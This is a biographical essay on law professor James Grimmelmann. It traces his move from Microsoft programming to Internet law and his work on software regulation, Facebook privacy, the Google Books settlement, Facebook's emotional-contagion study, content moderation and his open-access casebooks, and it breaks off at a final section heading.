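# James Grimmelmann: a career from programming to Internet law and generative AI

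## From Microsoft programmer to law professor, 1999 to 2007

James Grimmelmann is a legal scholar who works on Internet law, the rules that govern online services, software and the information that passes through them. According to Creative Commons' *James Grimmelmann*, he is the Tessler Family Professor of Digital and Information Law at Cornell Law School and at Cornell Tech, Cornell University's graduate campus in New York City. He started out as a programmer at Microsoft.

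Grimmelmann himself is the main source on why he left programming. In *Origin Story*, a blog post of 12 January, Grimmelmann (2026) records the answer he gives when people ask how he got into Internet law, and warns that it is "a polished and refracted version of what actually happened". Institutional biographies confirm most of the dates but don't cover his motives. He also wrote a post in May 2001, during his last weeks at Microsoft, and the two accounts don't quite match.

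### Two years at Microsoft

Grimmelmann graduated from Harvard in 1999, summa cum laude in computer science, with a senior thesis titled *Quantum Computation: An Introduction*, according to *James Grimmelmann*, his entry in Justia's directory of lawyers. Late that summer he joined Microsoft Research in Seattle, in a group that made tools for compilers, the programs that turn code into instructions a machine can run. He had interned there during college. In *Origin Story*, Grimmelmann recalls that he planned to stay a few years, find some problems worth solving, and then either remain in the industry or go back for a PhD.

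A reorganisation eliminated the group that autumn. He spent a miserable winter under a new manager and then a spring trying to transfer, and told the vice president of Microsoft Research that he would quit if he had to stay where he was. In mid-2000 he moved to the product team for NetDocs, a web-based office suite, and worked on its handling of XML, a text format for structured data. *Microsofts New Challenge* (Galli, 2001), an article in the trade paper eWeek, described NetDocs as a single integrated application and a potential threat to Microsoft Office from inside the company.

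In an October 2000 diary for the environmental magazine Grist, Grimmelmann (2000) put his total time at Microsoft at a year and a half, which roughly fits a start in late summer 1999 plus an internship. He doesn't sound like someone about to leave. For most of the entry, he lists the free toys, mugs and T-shirts the company had given him and worries about the waste.

In *Origin Story*, Grimmelmann writes that NetDocs ended in late spring 2001 and calls it the most expensive cancelled project in Microsoft's history. His date is a few weeks late. Galli (2001), in *NetDocs Succumbs to XP*, reported on 16 April that Microsoft had put the 400-member team under the management of Office, its rival. Grimmelmann's post from the time, *A Sense of Direction* (The Laboratorium, 2001), also supports the earlier date. He writes that a friend phoned him in early April, while he was on vacation, and told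 him to look at the news site ZDNet because his group no longer existed.

The two accounts differ more on why he quit. In 2026 he described slowly realising that programming, which had been fun part-time in college, was "a tedious slog" as a job. He liked his colleagues but hated working in a team, and he could see himself hating the whole thing in ten years. In May 2001, with three weeks left at Microsoft, he wrote that he had known he would go the instant he heard the news. He said he still enjoyed the work but enjoyed writing more. He planned to move to Boston, teach a section of a computer science course, take odd jobs and try to get published, which he summed up as "Public intellectual or bust." Law was on his list of things to write about, but the plan didn't include law school.

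He did spend the year in Boston, where he worked part-time at Harvard, writing reports on study abroad and on a proposed move of the science departments. By his own account, he also failed miserably as a freelance writer. *Origin Story* adds that he already had a strong sense that law was where he belonged. He may have felt that way and kept it off the blog, but it seems more likely that, as a professor, he remembers the pull of law as stronger than it was in 2001.

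### Lessig's *Code* and the Napster case

Some of that pull was real, though, and it predated NetDocs. On a flight home in December 1999, Grimmelmann read *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace*, which the law professor Lawrence Lessig had published that year.

Lessig argued that law is only one of four things that constrain people. The others are social norms, markets and architecture, by which he meant the physical world as people have built it. His example was a neighbour's air-conditioned house, empty for the weekend. The law of trespass and the norm against being a bad neighbour take effect after somebody has broken in, while the lock on the door works beforehand. Lessig classed software with the lock, since a website's password check keeps intruders out instead of threatening them with a penalty. His slogan "code is law" means that software can constrain behaviour as effectively as law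 can. He added that governments and businesses can put pressure on the people who write software, and through them on everybody who uses it, so technical decisions about the Internet become questions of social policy. Lessig (1999) made the same case in an article, *The Law of the Horse*. Grimmelmann credits that article with doing more than any other single work to create the field of Internet law, in his course notes *Introduction to The Law of Software*.

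In *Origin Story*, Grimmelmann calls *Code* the most revelatory book he has ever read and his own career "a series of footnotes to Lessig". Lessig, a law professor, understood computers better than anyone Grimmelmann knew, which suggested to him that lawyers had some way of finding things out about technology that programmers lacked. He had assumed that legal writing was dull and mostly theatre, but he began reading it in the lawsuits that programmers were following at the time: the government's antitrust case against his own employer, the fight over DeCSS (a program that unlocked DVDs), and Napster. He found the judges logical and their way of approaching a problem oddly familiar.

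The Napster case illustrates the kind of material he was reading. Napster's software let people copy music files from one another's computers, and the record companies sued. Copyright reserves certain acts, chiefly copying, to the owner of a work, and doing any of them without permission or a legal excuse is infringement. But the songs were stored on the users' computers, and the users made the copies. The companies therefore had to show that the users were infringing and that Napster was liable for it, either because it had knowingly helped or because it stood to profit from infringement it could have stopped.

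The case against Napster would fail if its users had a legal excuse, so its lawyers argued fair use, the US defence that permits some unlicensed uses of copyrighted works. Judges decide fair use case by case on four statutory factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken, and the effect on the market for the original. Napster argued, among other things, that people were sampling songs before buying them. The courts rejected this because users were taking whole songs and the free copies hurt the market for recordings. Hilden (2001) explained in *The Ninth Circuit's Napster Decision* that in February 2001 the appeals court upheld a preliminary injunction, an order that restrains a defendant before trial, but required changes to its terms. Rayburn (2001), in *After Napster*, dates the final version to 5 March, a month before NetDocs ended.

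Much of this would suit a programmer, because the claim against Napster proceeds in steps, each depending on the one before. Fair use is different because judges have no formula for combining the four factors. Grimmelmann returned to that difference at Yale.

### Yale and LawMeme

Grimmelmann must have entered Yale Law School in 2002, a year after leaving Microsoft, because Justia dates his three-year J.D. to 2005. Yale is known for producing law professors, and he told himself that if he didn't become one he would go back to programming rather than practise law.

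Within weeks he was writing for LawMeme, which Pacifici (2002), in *Yale Information Society Project*, described as a weblog on law and technology sponsored by Yale's Information Society Project and written by law students. On 30 September, Grimmelmann (2002) published *Law School in a Nutshell, Part 1* to teach programmers to read a legal brief. His example came from *Eldred v. Ashcroft*, in which Lessig and others were asking the Supreme Court to strike down an extension of existing copyrights. He suggested that readers think of legal language as a programming language called Legal, which may have been clean once but had since been through a thousand years of "feature creep and cut-and-paste coding". A docket number is a unique ID, and a citation such as 480 U.S. 678 is an address that points to page 678 in volume 480 of the Supreme Court's official reports. The citation looks cryptic because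 lawyers designed the format for shelves of bound volumes, and he thought it rather clever for that purpose.

He became LawMeme's editor-in-chief and a member of the *Yale Law Journal*, and he interned at Creative Commons, which publishes free copyright licences, and at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. An older biography on the website of the Federalist Society, a lawyers' association at whose events he has spoken, lists all these roles. While still a student, he also wrote *Seven Ways in Which Code Equals Law* (2003) with Cindy Cohn, a lawyer at the Foundation. They expected neither absolute view to win, whether the programmers' belief that code would make law irrelevant or the legislators' belief that law could dictate code. They pointed out that virus writers did go to jail and that DeCSS was still available everywhere.

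### "Regulation by Software"

Grimmelmann published a longer treatment, *Regulation by Software* (2005), in the *Yale Law Journal* as a "note", the term law reviews use for a student article. In it, he accepts Lessig's claim that software regulates people but disputes Lessig's further claim that it does so in the way architecture does.

Grimmelmann starts from three properties of software. It is *automated*, so it runs without further human decisions once the programmer has finished. It is *immediate*, meaning that it prevents a forbidden act instead of punishing it afterwards. For example, a calculator program doesn't need a penalty for writing letters because nobody can write letters on it. Walls share these two properties, but software is also *plastic*, since a programmer can build any rule that she can state precisely. Grimmelmann imagines a virtual soda machine that gives its whole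 stock to anyone who pays a dime during a particular five-minute period before dawn on one Wednesday a month, and then presses the cola button three times fast enough. An architect couldn't build that rule into a physical structure. Legislators can write rules as intricate as they like, but they need judges and marshals to apply them. Grimmelmann concludes that software belongs in its own category because it combines the detail of law with the automatic operation of a wall.

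Four consequences follow:

- **Software works by rules, never by standards.** A rule settles cases in advance, while a standard leaves someone to judge each case. With no person in the loop there is no discretion, however complicated the rule becomes. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, followed a rule so complex that its own programmers couldn't have applied it.
- **The rules can be invisible.** Users see only that one action works and another doesn't. Most streaming players of the time had no "save" button, and users might never have guessed that somebody left it out on purpose.
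- **Nobody can ignore the rules.** Neighbours and business partners often settle matters by custom without knowing or caring what the law is, and a court stays out of it unless one of them sues. Software applies its rule every time, and people who would have agreed on something else must then spend effort undoing the result.
- **Software fails suddenly.** Testing a legal loophole takes years, and a judge may close it on grounds of fairness. Testing a hole in a program takes milliseconds, and no one is watching.

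Someone choosing a regulator can check whether each effect on this list helps or hurts. By that test, software is well suited to regulating online marketplaces. Traders want clear rules, eBay left buyers and sellers to arrange shipping by e-mail, and hardly anyone gains by evading the system when fees are small.

His other worked example is digital rights management, or DRM, the software that music and film companies use to limit copying. In 2005, Apple's iTunes store sold encrypted songs that only Apple's program could play. The rules were precise, which is useful to a buyer. But fair use is a standard, and a program can't weigh its four factors. Grimmelmann acknowledges that many people think the vagueness of fair use is a defect, and that for them a firm rule might be an improvement. The lack of transparency bothers him more. One e-book edition of the US Constitution didn't allow printing,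 and readers couldn't tell whether anyone had intended that. Some customers found that their songs stopped playing when they moved abroad, though copyright law doesn't restrict carrying a music collection across a border.

DRM's worst problem is fragility. Users have strong reasons to break a DRM system and need to find only one hole, because a single unprotected copy of a song can circulate freely. A Norwegian teenager had broken the protection on DVDs. Congress had already made it illegal to distribute tools for breaking such protection, in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, and Grimmelmann reads that statute as an admission that the software could not protect works on its own. He gives DRM "a yellow warning sign" but does not reject it, since the usual alternatives, such as a levy to pay artists for free copying, would also need large software systems.

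Law bloggers commented on the note as soon as it appeared. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Code Is Law, Or Is It?*, Orin Kerr recommended it but doubted Lessig's slogan, arguing that if whatever shapes behaviour counts as law, then so do physics, greed and human eyesight. A reader replying to Freedom to Tinker's *Regulation by Software*, a favourable summary of the note, took the doubt further, arguing that tennis shoes also regulate their wearers but nobody finds it useful to say so. The reader asked why it should be useful to say this about software just because software is buggier or more secretive than a shoe.

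That argument works better against the slogan than against the note, because Grimmelmann is comparing tools that a regulator might choose between, and a tennis shoe is not an alternative to a statute. But his examples are weaker evidence than they look, because the failures of DRM and the success of eBay were common knowledge by 2005. His four consequences explain these results but did not predict them.

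### Clerkship, fellowship and first teaching

After graduating, he clerked for Judge Maryanne Trump Barry of the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit and then returned to Yale as a fellow, according to Just Security's *James Grimmelmann*. A law clerk helps a judge do research and draft opinions, usually for a year or two. The clerkship was over by September 2006, when a fellow blogger welcomed him back to regular posting in *James Grimmelmann Lifts the Cone of Silence* (2006). The blogger also announced Grimmelmann's next two jobs, as a resident fellow of the Information Society Project, LawMeme's sponsor, and as an adjunct professor at New York Law School.

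The adjunct post lasted for the 2006–07 academic year, according to Justia, and in 2007 the school made him an associate professor. In January 2026 he wrote that he was in his nineteenth year as a law professor, which matches a 2007 start.

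## Four disputes in Internet law: Facebook privacy, Google Books, user experiments and content moderation

Grimmelmann taught at New York Law School from 2007 and visited at Georgetown. He then worked at the University of Maryland from 2012 to 2016, where he was also affiliated with the Institute for Advanced Computer Studies. He took up all four disputes while in these posts, though the one over content moderation reached the Supreme Court long after he left Maryland.

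### Why people overshare on Facebook

By early 2009 Facebook had more than 175 million users, and some of them had lost jobs or internships over what was on their profiles. Grimmelmann thought it was mostly wrong to blame the company. In *Saving Facebook* (2009), an article in the *Iowa Law Review*, he compared the users to "ghost riders", people who climb out of a moving car and dance on it with nobody at the wheel. Regulators who studied only the site would end up with the equivalent of warning stickers on the car, so he wanted to know why users took such risks.

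Grimmelmann argues that people use Facebook to show others who they are, keep up friendships and belong to a group, none of which they can do without telling other people something. The site's design adds pressure to share. A contact request arrives with a real name and a photograph, so turning it down feels rude, and people end up sharing their profiles with acquaintances they barely know.

The social features also make the site look safer than it is. Users see their friends' faces but can't see strangers reading the page, whereas in a restaurant they could look around to see who might be listening. They also assume that somebody must have checked the risks because all their friends have joined, though their friends joined on the same assumption.

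In one of Grimmelmann's examples, from the University of Illinois in 2006, a police officer saw a student urinating in a bush, and the student ran away. Another student at the scene denied knowing him. The officer found the two listed as friends on Facebook and ticketed both. Grimmelmann concedes that they are not very sympathetic victims, but he thinks the case is typical because the harm came from one person looking at what others had posted, and Facebook only supplied the means. He calls such harms "peer-to-peer" privacy violations.

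Privacy notices do little about them. In a 2006 survey of Facebook users, 77% had never read the site's privacy policy, and those who said they had read it understood it no better than those who hadn't. A careful reader would have learned mainly that anything on the site might become public.

He also argued against relying on privacy settings, although he thought Facebook's were the most comprehensive he had ever seen. British researchers found that almost half of social-network users left their settings on the default, and in a security company's test a similar share of Facebook users accepted a plastic frog as a contact. Better design might fix some of that. The deeper problem, which he had described in his student note, is that software works by rules and friendship doesn't. The two students in Illinois would have needed a setting that made them friends except when the police asked. Settings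 also can't stop someone who is allowed to see a post from showing it to someone else.

### Which privacy remedies he accepted

Grimmelmann rejected several popular remedies for Facebook's privacy problems because they ignored why people used the site. He thought bans on teenagers would fail because teenagers lie about their age, and would deprive them of a valuable social space. Limits on commercial data collection wouldn't stop an ex or an employer from looking at someone's profile. He called user "ownership" of data the worst idea of all. If two people are contacts, that fact belongs to both of them, so a right to carry it to another site lets each override the other's privacy choices. Grimmelmann sided with Facebook when it banned the blogger Robert Scoble's account because he had used a tool to copy his contacts' details to a rival service.

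The remedies he accepted were meant to narrow the gap between the privacy people expect and the privacy they get. Courts would stop assuming that a fact is public once a few people know it, so someone who spread a friend's restricted posts could be sued. Police could use whatever they saw by logging in as ordinary users, but would need a warrant to demand hidden material from Facebook. The company would need a user's consent before putting their name and picture in advertisements. Users could consent to one advertisement at a time or to those from a particular source, such as books sold on Amazon, but agreeing to the advertising program as a whole wouldn't count. People who had left the site, or never joined, could have their data deleted. One man who wanted to leave had been told to remove about 2,500 items by hand.

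He also wanted consumer-protection law to cover sudden changes in how a site works. In 2006 Facebook introduced News Feed, which sent each user a running list of what their contacts were doing. Users could already find this information, but only by visiting a contact's profile. Grimmelmann argues that a site's original design amounts to a representation about how it will use people's information, and that a drastic change violates that representation.

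Susan Freiwald, another law professor, published a comment on the article. Grimmelmann restates her objections in his reply, also called *Saving Facebook* (2009). She pointed out that he said the market wouldn't give users more privacy but told several stories in which angry users made Facebook retreat. He wrote "Touché," but answered that protest was unreliable protection, since users got almost as upset about a new page layout as about News Feed and then forgot both. She also objected that he had brushed aside the company's own use of data. He agreed that this was a real threat and said he had meant only that rules on commercial data would not fix snooping among users. If Facebook had to ask permission every time one person's information reached another, he argued, people would soon click "yes" without reading.

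Later events gave both of them some support. In November 2011 Facebook agreed to settle charges brought by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). One charge was that in December 2009 it had made friends lists public without warning, including lists that users might have marked private. The settlement required Facebook to get users' express consent before overriding their privacy choices, which is close to what Grimmelmann had proposed. In its announcement, the FTC credited complaints from privacy and consumer groups and didn't mention him. Another charge was that posts limited to "Friends Only" still reached outside applications that those friends used. That leak was both peer-to-peer and commercial, so the distinction between the two was less clear than he had presented it.

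A class action over Facebook's use of members' names and pictures in paid "Sponsored Stories" also partly tested his advertising remedy. The class included about 150 million people. According to the law firm Hunton, a federal court approved a $20 million settlement in August 2013.

### The Google Books settlement

Grimmelmann's other big project of 2009 also centred on class actions. In December 2004 Google announced that it would scan the collections of several major research libraries. Anyone could search the scans. If a book was still in copyright and the copyright owner hadn't given instructions, Google showed "snippets", a few lines around the search term. Grimmelmann estimated that perhaps 70% of all books fell into that group. He set out the dispute in *The Google Book Search Settlement* (2009), a paper for the American Constitution Society, a lawyers' organisation.

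A group of authors led by the Authors Guild sued Google in September 2005, and five publishers followed a month later. Google pleaded fair use. It was a commercial company and it copied whole books, which both counted against it, but it made the copies to build an index, not to give them to readers.

The authors had sued as a class, with a few named plaintiffs acting for everyone in the same position. The class eventually included everyone who owned a US copyright interest in a book. A class settlement binds all members who don't opt out. *Why the Google Book Settlement Failed*, in Communications of the ACM, explains that a judge therefore has to approve it, whereas ordinary litigants can usually settle as they please.

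The parties announced their settlement on 28 October 2008. It would have required Google to pay about $125 million and allowed it to continue scanning. Although the plaintiffs had sued over scanning and snippets, the settlement would also have let Google sell online access to whole books, individually or by subscription, from a catalogue of roughly ten million titles. Copyright owners would have received 63% of the revenue through a new body, the Book Rights Registry, run by authors and publishers.

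The bookstore could also sell "orphan works", books in copyright whose owners nobody can find. A seller normally needs the owner's permission, which a missing owner can't give. The settlement included owners unless they opted out, so Google would have a licence to orphan works by default. A competitor had nobody to ask for the same licence. It would have had to scan millions of books, wait for a class action and hope to settle on similar terms.

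Grimmelmann nevertheless wanted the judge to approve the deal, with conditions. In *How to Fix the Google Book Search Settlement* (2009) he called it "a universal win compared with the status quo". Many scholars would have preferred Google to keep litigating and win a fair-use ruling that everybody could use. He replied that Google might lose, and that the decision to settle was Google's, since it had taken the risk of being sued.

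Most of his conditions concerned the power that Google and the Registry would hold. *Analysis of Google Book settlement* (2009), a blog post, quotes his recommendations, including seats for libraries and readers on the Registry's board, an antitrust decree binding the Registry, and the same terms for future authors as for current ones. He also wanted to strike the "most-favored-nations" clause, which would have entitled Google to any better terms the Registry later gave a rival. In the journal article, he added protection for readers' privacy, public access to the databases of copyright owners, and some other way for the public to get any book Google chose to leave out.

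Grimmelmann also objected to the procedure. Libraries and readers could at least lobby Congress, which had been debating what to do about orphan works, but in a lawsuit two sets of private parties wrote the rules. He called the move brilliant but also "a dangerous use of the judicial power".

To let more people take part, he and his students at New York Law School built the Public Index, a website that opened in the summer of 2009. Readers could browse the settlement there, comment on it section by section, and find the court filings. The agreement was long and technical, and few of the people it bound would otherwise have read it. Grimmelmann disclosed that his book-search project at the school had received money from Microsoft, his former employer and a competitor of Google. That is a reason for some caution, though he began by recommending approval, which a paid opponent would be unlikely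 to do.

By October he had become more doubtful. In a blog post, *GBS* (The Laboratorium, 2009), he wrote that existing law could not support the original settlement and that approving it might set a precedent for abuse in other cases. The parties filed a revised version in November. In his slides for a talk the following February, *The Google Books Settlement* (2010), he noted that the revision dropped most foreign countries and added a fiduciary to look after unclaimed works, but still treated silence as consent.

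The hardest argument for the deal's critics to answer was that rejecting it might leave many books hard to obtain. Lemley (2009), a Stanford law professor who disclosed that Google was paying him in the case, pointed out that many of these books were no longer on sale and that some were available only in major research libraries.

Judge Denny Chin rejected the revised Google Books settlement in March 2011. He thought it went far beyond the original dispute, would reward Google for copying without permission, and would settle a question about orphan works that Congress should decide. He suggested that many objections would disappear if copyright owners had to opt in. That change would also have excluded orphan works, because their missing owners couldn't opt in. In a 2013 article, Grimmelmann generalised the problem to class actions that excuse a defendant's future conduct. He argued that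 class members can't sensibly value a claim over something that hasn't happened yet, and that a defendant already released from liability has less reason to behave well.

The lawsuit then returned to the question of fair use, and Google won. Chin ruled in November 2013 that the scanning and snippets were lawful, and the appeals court agreed in October 2015, mainly because a searchable index serves a different purpose from a book and snippets are a poor substitute for reading one. The scholars who had wanted the case litigated got the precedent they hoped for, and Grimmelmann had been too pessimistic about the odds. But the rulings covered only searching and gave no one the right to sell orphan works, which had been the most valuable and most worrying part of the settlement.

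### Facebook's emotional-contagion experiment

In June 2014 Adam Kramer of Facebook and two academics, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, published a study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* on whether moods spread through a social network. For one week in January 2012, Facebook had altered the News Feeds of 689,003 users without telling them.

A program classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one word from a standard list. Some users then saw fewer of their friends' positive posts and others saw fewer negative ones, while control groups had posts left out at random. The researchers counted emotional words in what the users then wrote. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand, and slightly more negative words. Cutting negative posts had the opposite effect. The differences were statistically reliable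 because the sample was so large, but they were tiny, and a change in vocabulary isn't necessarily a change in mood.

The public anger was about consent. The paper's justification was that users had agreed to Facebook's data policy when they signed up. Grimmelmann and Leslie Meltzer Henry, a Maryland colleague who worked on bioethics, argued that this was both unethical and illegal. The federal rules on human-subjects research, known as the Common Rule, require an ethics board to review a study in advance. They also normally require informed consent, which means telling people about the purpose and risks and letting them refuse. A general policy that people accept to open an account does neither, and Facebook's didn't even mention research until four months after the experiment.

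The Common Rule mostly applies to federally funded research, and Facebook had paid for this experiment itself. But Grimmelmann and Henry relied on a 2002 statute in their own state, Maryland, that requires anyone who does human-subjects research there to follow the federal rules, whoever pays. They wrote to Facebook and to OkCupid, a dating site that had boasted of telling badly matched users that they were good matches. They also asked Maryland's attorney general to act.

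They also complained about the universities' role. Hancock was then at Cornell, whose ethics board had decided it had nothing to review because Facebook ran the experiment and Hancock worked only with the results. Grimmelmann called this "IRB laundering", after the institutional review boards that approve such studies. If this were allowed, any academic could avoid review by getting a company to handle the subjects.

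Kramer apologised for the anxiety the paper had caused but defended its purpose, which was to test the common worry that friends' cheerful posts make people feel worse. OkCupid's co-founder Christian Rudder said that every website experiments on its users. The bioethicist Michelle Meyer argued more persuasively that Facebook was always choosing which posts to show, and nobody knew how its ordinary choices affected people. It seems odd to object when a company compares two versions of its product but not when it imposes one of them on everybody without testing it. If publishing such studies brings legal trouble, companies will keep running them but stop publishing the results.

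Meyer's policy argument is hard to answer. The Common Rule defines research as work meant to contribute to general knowledge, so it may not cover a company that tests the same change purely to increase its profits. Her side's legal argument is incomplete, though, because only an ethics board can waive consent for a low-risk study. A board might well have done so here, but the researchers can't grant themselves a waiver.

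The journal published an expression of concern in July 2014 but did not retract the paper. In October, Facebook announced that it would review sensitive studies more closely internally. No court ever ruled on the Maryland theory. The episode strengthened Freiwald's objection to the earlier article, because this time Facebook itself had done what users minded.

### Moderation, from MetaFilter to the Supreme Court

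Grimmelmann next wrote about content moderation, which includes a company's decisions about which posts people see. *The Virtues of Moderation* (2015) opens with the *Los Angeles Times*'s 2005 "wikitorial", an editorial on the Iraq War that any reader could rewrite. The newspaper put it up on a Friday, and by Sunday vandals had filled it with obscenity and pornography. The newspaper had copied Wikipedia's software without the arrangements that protect Wikipedia from vandals.

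Grimmelmann calls those arrangements moderation, meaning the ways a community governs participation to encourage cooperation and prevent abuse. He sorts them into exclusion, pricing, organizing and norm-setting. In *The Virtues of Moderation* (2015), a summary for readers of the blog The Laboratorium, he notes that moderators can do any of these before or after the fact, and by hand or by computer.

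One of his case studies, the long-running discussion site MetaFilter, used all four methods. Its pricing was a one-time five-dollar fee for new members, which applied automatically and in advance. Its staff banned people who caused trouble, and the fee made bans more effective because a spammer had to pay again for each new account. Staff also organized the site by manually deleting weak or duplicate posts after they appeared. Norm-setting happened largely in a separate section, MetaTalk, where members argued about how the site should run. In April 2015 a member called alms (2015) posted the article there, in a thread also titled *The Virtues of Moderation*, and members discussed it.

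The example also updates his student note, in which he described software's inability to exercise judgment as its great weakness. MetaFilter left judgment to people and used software for the simple tasks. But MetaFilter's small staff could know the regulars and read much of what they wrote, which is impossible at Facebook's scale. Facebook users who dislike its decisions also have fewer places to go.

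Politicians in Florida and Texas made a version of that complaint in 2021, when they passed laws against what they saw as censorship of conservatives by large platforms. Florida restricted the removal or demotion of posts by political candidates and news organisations. Texas barred platforms from removing posts because of their viewpoint. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Facebook's owner, challenged both laws under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. One appeals court blocked most of Florida's law, and another upheld the Texas law.

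In December 2023, Grimmelmann joined a group of scholars in filing an amicus brief, a written argument from people outside the lawsuit. The platforms claimed a right to speak by choosing what to publish, while the scholars based their argument on users' rights as listeners. They argued that people have a right to choose what they read, and that a platform that can't filter forces everybody to wade through posts they find repulsive or boring.

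Grimmelmann had used similar reasoning in "Speech Engines", a 2014 article on whether the law should treat search results as Google's own speech or as a neutral channel for other people's. He proposed treating a search engine as an adviser that is free to judge relevance for itself but must be loyal to the user.

The argument is weaker for social media than for search, because someone who types a query has said what they want, while a feed reflects the platform's guess about what they want and its interest in keeping them scrolling. Texas could say that its law also helped listeners, by letting them hear views that a platform had removed. The scholars answered that willing listeners could seek out those views without everyone else having to receive them.

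In July 2024 the Supreme Court set aside both appeals-court decisions and sent the cases back. All nine justices agreed that the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered, which might include direct messages and online marketplaces as well as news feeds. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, added that a platform engages in protected expression when it selects and arranges posts under its own content standards, and that Texas could not interfere just to get a different balance of views. This was the platforms' argument rather than the scholars'. The majority expressly left open whether the same reasoning applies to a feed that responds only to how users behave and applies no standards of its own.

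## The casebook and the Laboratorium blog

Grimmelmann has taught Internet law since 2006, for most of that time from his own casebook, *Internet Law: Cases and Problems*. A casebook is a law-school textbook of edited court decisions with notes and questions. He has kept his blog, the Laboratorium, for even longer. Readers can get both for free.

### A casebook for $30, or for nothing

The first edition came out in July 2011. Grimmelmann's post announcing it, The Laboratorium's *Internet Law* (2011), discussed price before contents. A casebook from a major publisher cost $150 or more, and a law student's books could cost over $1,000 a year. These prices had bothered him as a student, and as a professor he saw students get through a whole semester by borrowing the library's copy for three hours at a time.

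He published instead with Semaphore Press, which sells casebooks as PDF downloads. The files have no DRM, the software that limits copying and that he had examined in his student note, so buyers can print them, annotate them and copy them to other devices. The suggested price was $30, and anyone who couldn't afford that could pay less. In *Internet Law*, a notice of the twelfth edition, Grimmelmann told readers where to find the "freeride" button on the payment page.

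The suggested price is still $30, so after fifteen years of inflation the book is a good deal cheaper in real terms. The paperback's price has risen from $65.25 in 2018 to $75.10. Grimmelmann reports on the book's homepage, *Internet Law*, that more than fifty law schools have used it and that a third of the net revenue from the fifteenth edition goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, where he once interned. It's unclear how many students pay the full $30. When a reader of the 2011 post asked how the model was doing, the reply was that law schools weren't in session in August.

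Another law professor, Goldman (2026), in *Announcing the 2026 Edition of My Internet Law Casebook*, offers a rival book, now in its seventeenth edition, for $10 as a PDF and $20 in softcover. Grimmelmann's costs nearly four times as much in print. He argues for Semaphore by comparing it with the major publishers, however, and his book is still inexpensive next to theirs.

Biographies of Grimmelmann tend to cite old editions of his casebook. His page at Just Security still lists the fifth, but the current one is the sixteenth. His notice of the new edition is undated. He revises the book every summer, and the twelfth edition of *Internet Law Cases and Problems* came out in July 2022, so the sixteenth dates from 2026.

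### What the book asks of students

Each section of the casebook covers a few closely related questions, such as how the constitutional limits on searches and forced confessions apply to computers. Several sections make up a chapter on one area of law, such as privacy or copyright. Grimmelmann looks for cases with clear reasoning and results that other courts have followed, then abridges them heavily. He adds short primers on how the Internet works, the basics of the First Amendment, and the history of telecommunications regulation.

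Five themes connect the chapters: Lessig's "code is law", governmental control, private power, online equality and "generativity", the capacity of a technology to support uses its makers never planned.

A course this broad is open to an objection that the judge Frank Easterbrook made in 1996, when he compared Internet law to "the law of the horse". Cases about horse sales, horse races and people kicked by horses have little in common except the horse, and he thought students would learn more from general courses on contracts and torts. Lessig wrote *The Law of the Horse* in reply. In *Internet Law*, the description of an early edition of the casebook, Grimmelmann (2014) accepts that the subject is a mixture but treats this as an advantage, because a single Internet case can raise problems from several fields and a practising lawyer has to deal with all of them.

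The book's dozens of problems give students practice at this, and most put the student in a particular job. In one, a prosecutor has to advise the police on what they may do with a suspect's laptop. In another, a non-profit staffer has to tell a senator politely whether a new encryption bill will break the Internet.

A third makes the student general counsel of an e-commerce firm, with the job of redesigning how the firm updates its terms of service so that the changes will stand up in court. Suppose the firm now just posts new terms on its website, and the old terms treat anyone who keeps shopping as having accepted them. A contract requires agreement, and people can't agree to a change they don't know about. Talk America, a telephone company, added an arbitration clause by posting a revised contract online. In 2007 a federal appeals court refused to hold a customer to the clause, because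 he had no duty to keep checking the website. The firm therefore has to tell its customers about the change.

An e-mail might be enough, but people ignore e-mails, so it would be safer to show the customer a notice at the next login and require a click on "I agree" before the next order.

The student should also limit the new terms to later orders. In 2009 a federal court in Texas refused to enforce an arbitration clause used by Blockbuster, the video-rental chain. Blockbuster could change its terms at any time, and nothing stopped it from applying a change to disputes that had already arisen, so it hadn't really promised anything. The student should have the firm record which version each customer accepted and when, since it may have to prove this years later.

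The sales department will complain that every extra click loses customers. The student then has to decide which changes are important enough to interrupt a purchase, which no court decision settles. Much of the answer is a specification for programmers.

### Why it needs a new edition every summer

Changes in the law make some revisions unavoidable. When the federal government repealed its network neutrality rules, which had stopped Internet providers from favouring some traffic, half of Grimmelmann's chapter on them immediately became obsolete. The sixteenth edition has new material on lawsuits over social-media addiction and on geofence warrants, which let police demand data about every phone that was in a given area at a given time. In *Internet Law*, his notice of that edition, Grimmelmann also mentions disputes over whether platforms are legally responsible for what their algorithms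 recommend.

Grimmelmann made other revisions because he changed his mind about what the subject is. People had asked him for years to cover drones, robots and the sharing economy, and he had answered that these weren't really Internet law. In *My Casebook Turns Six*, Grimmelmann (2016) wrote that he still thought so, but had added a section on them to the casebook because he had realised that Internet law could help lawyers think about these topics.

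The biggest change he describes came two years later. In *Internet Law*, Grimmelmann (2018) admitted feeling that the subject was "slipping through my fingers" and perhaps no longer made sense. He decided that Internet law had increasingly become the study of what happens on and around platforms, and rebuilt his chapter on private power to fit. He added a section on governments that use platforms as chokepoints and another on the rights of platforms against governments and users, three years before Florida and Texas passed their moderation laws.

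### A free textbook on intellectual property

In *Information Property*, Grimmelmann (2025) announced the public release of his second book, a textbook he had been working on since 2012 for his survey course on intellectual property. It began as a set of extra problems and became a coursepack, then a casebook and finally a textbook. He explains most of the law himself and includes only a few edited cases. An earlier version, *Patterns of Information Law*, was the coursepack for his fall 2016 course at Cornell Tech.

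He divides every field of intellectual property into the same seven topics: subject matter, ownership, procedures, similarity, prohibited conduct, secondary liability and defences. This makes it easier to compare fields that students usually learn one at a time. For example, someone who independently invents a patented machine still infringes the patent, but independently writing a song identical to a protected one doesn't infringe its copyright. The book also covers areas that a survey course might skip, including false advertising, geographic names for products, and the right of celebrities and others to control the use of their identity.

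Grimmelmann offers the PDF of *Information Property* for free and sells printed copies at cost. He released the book under a Creative Commons Attribution licence, so other teachers can rewrite, excerpt or republish it as long as they credit him. This gives readers more rights than the licence for *Internet Law*, which lets buyers copy the file for their personal use.

### Twenty-six years of blog software

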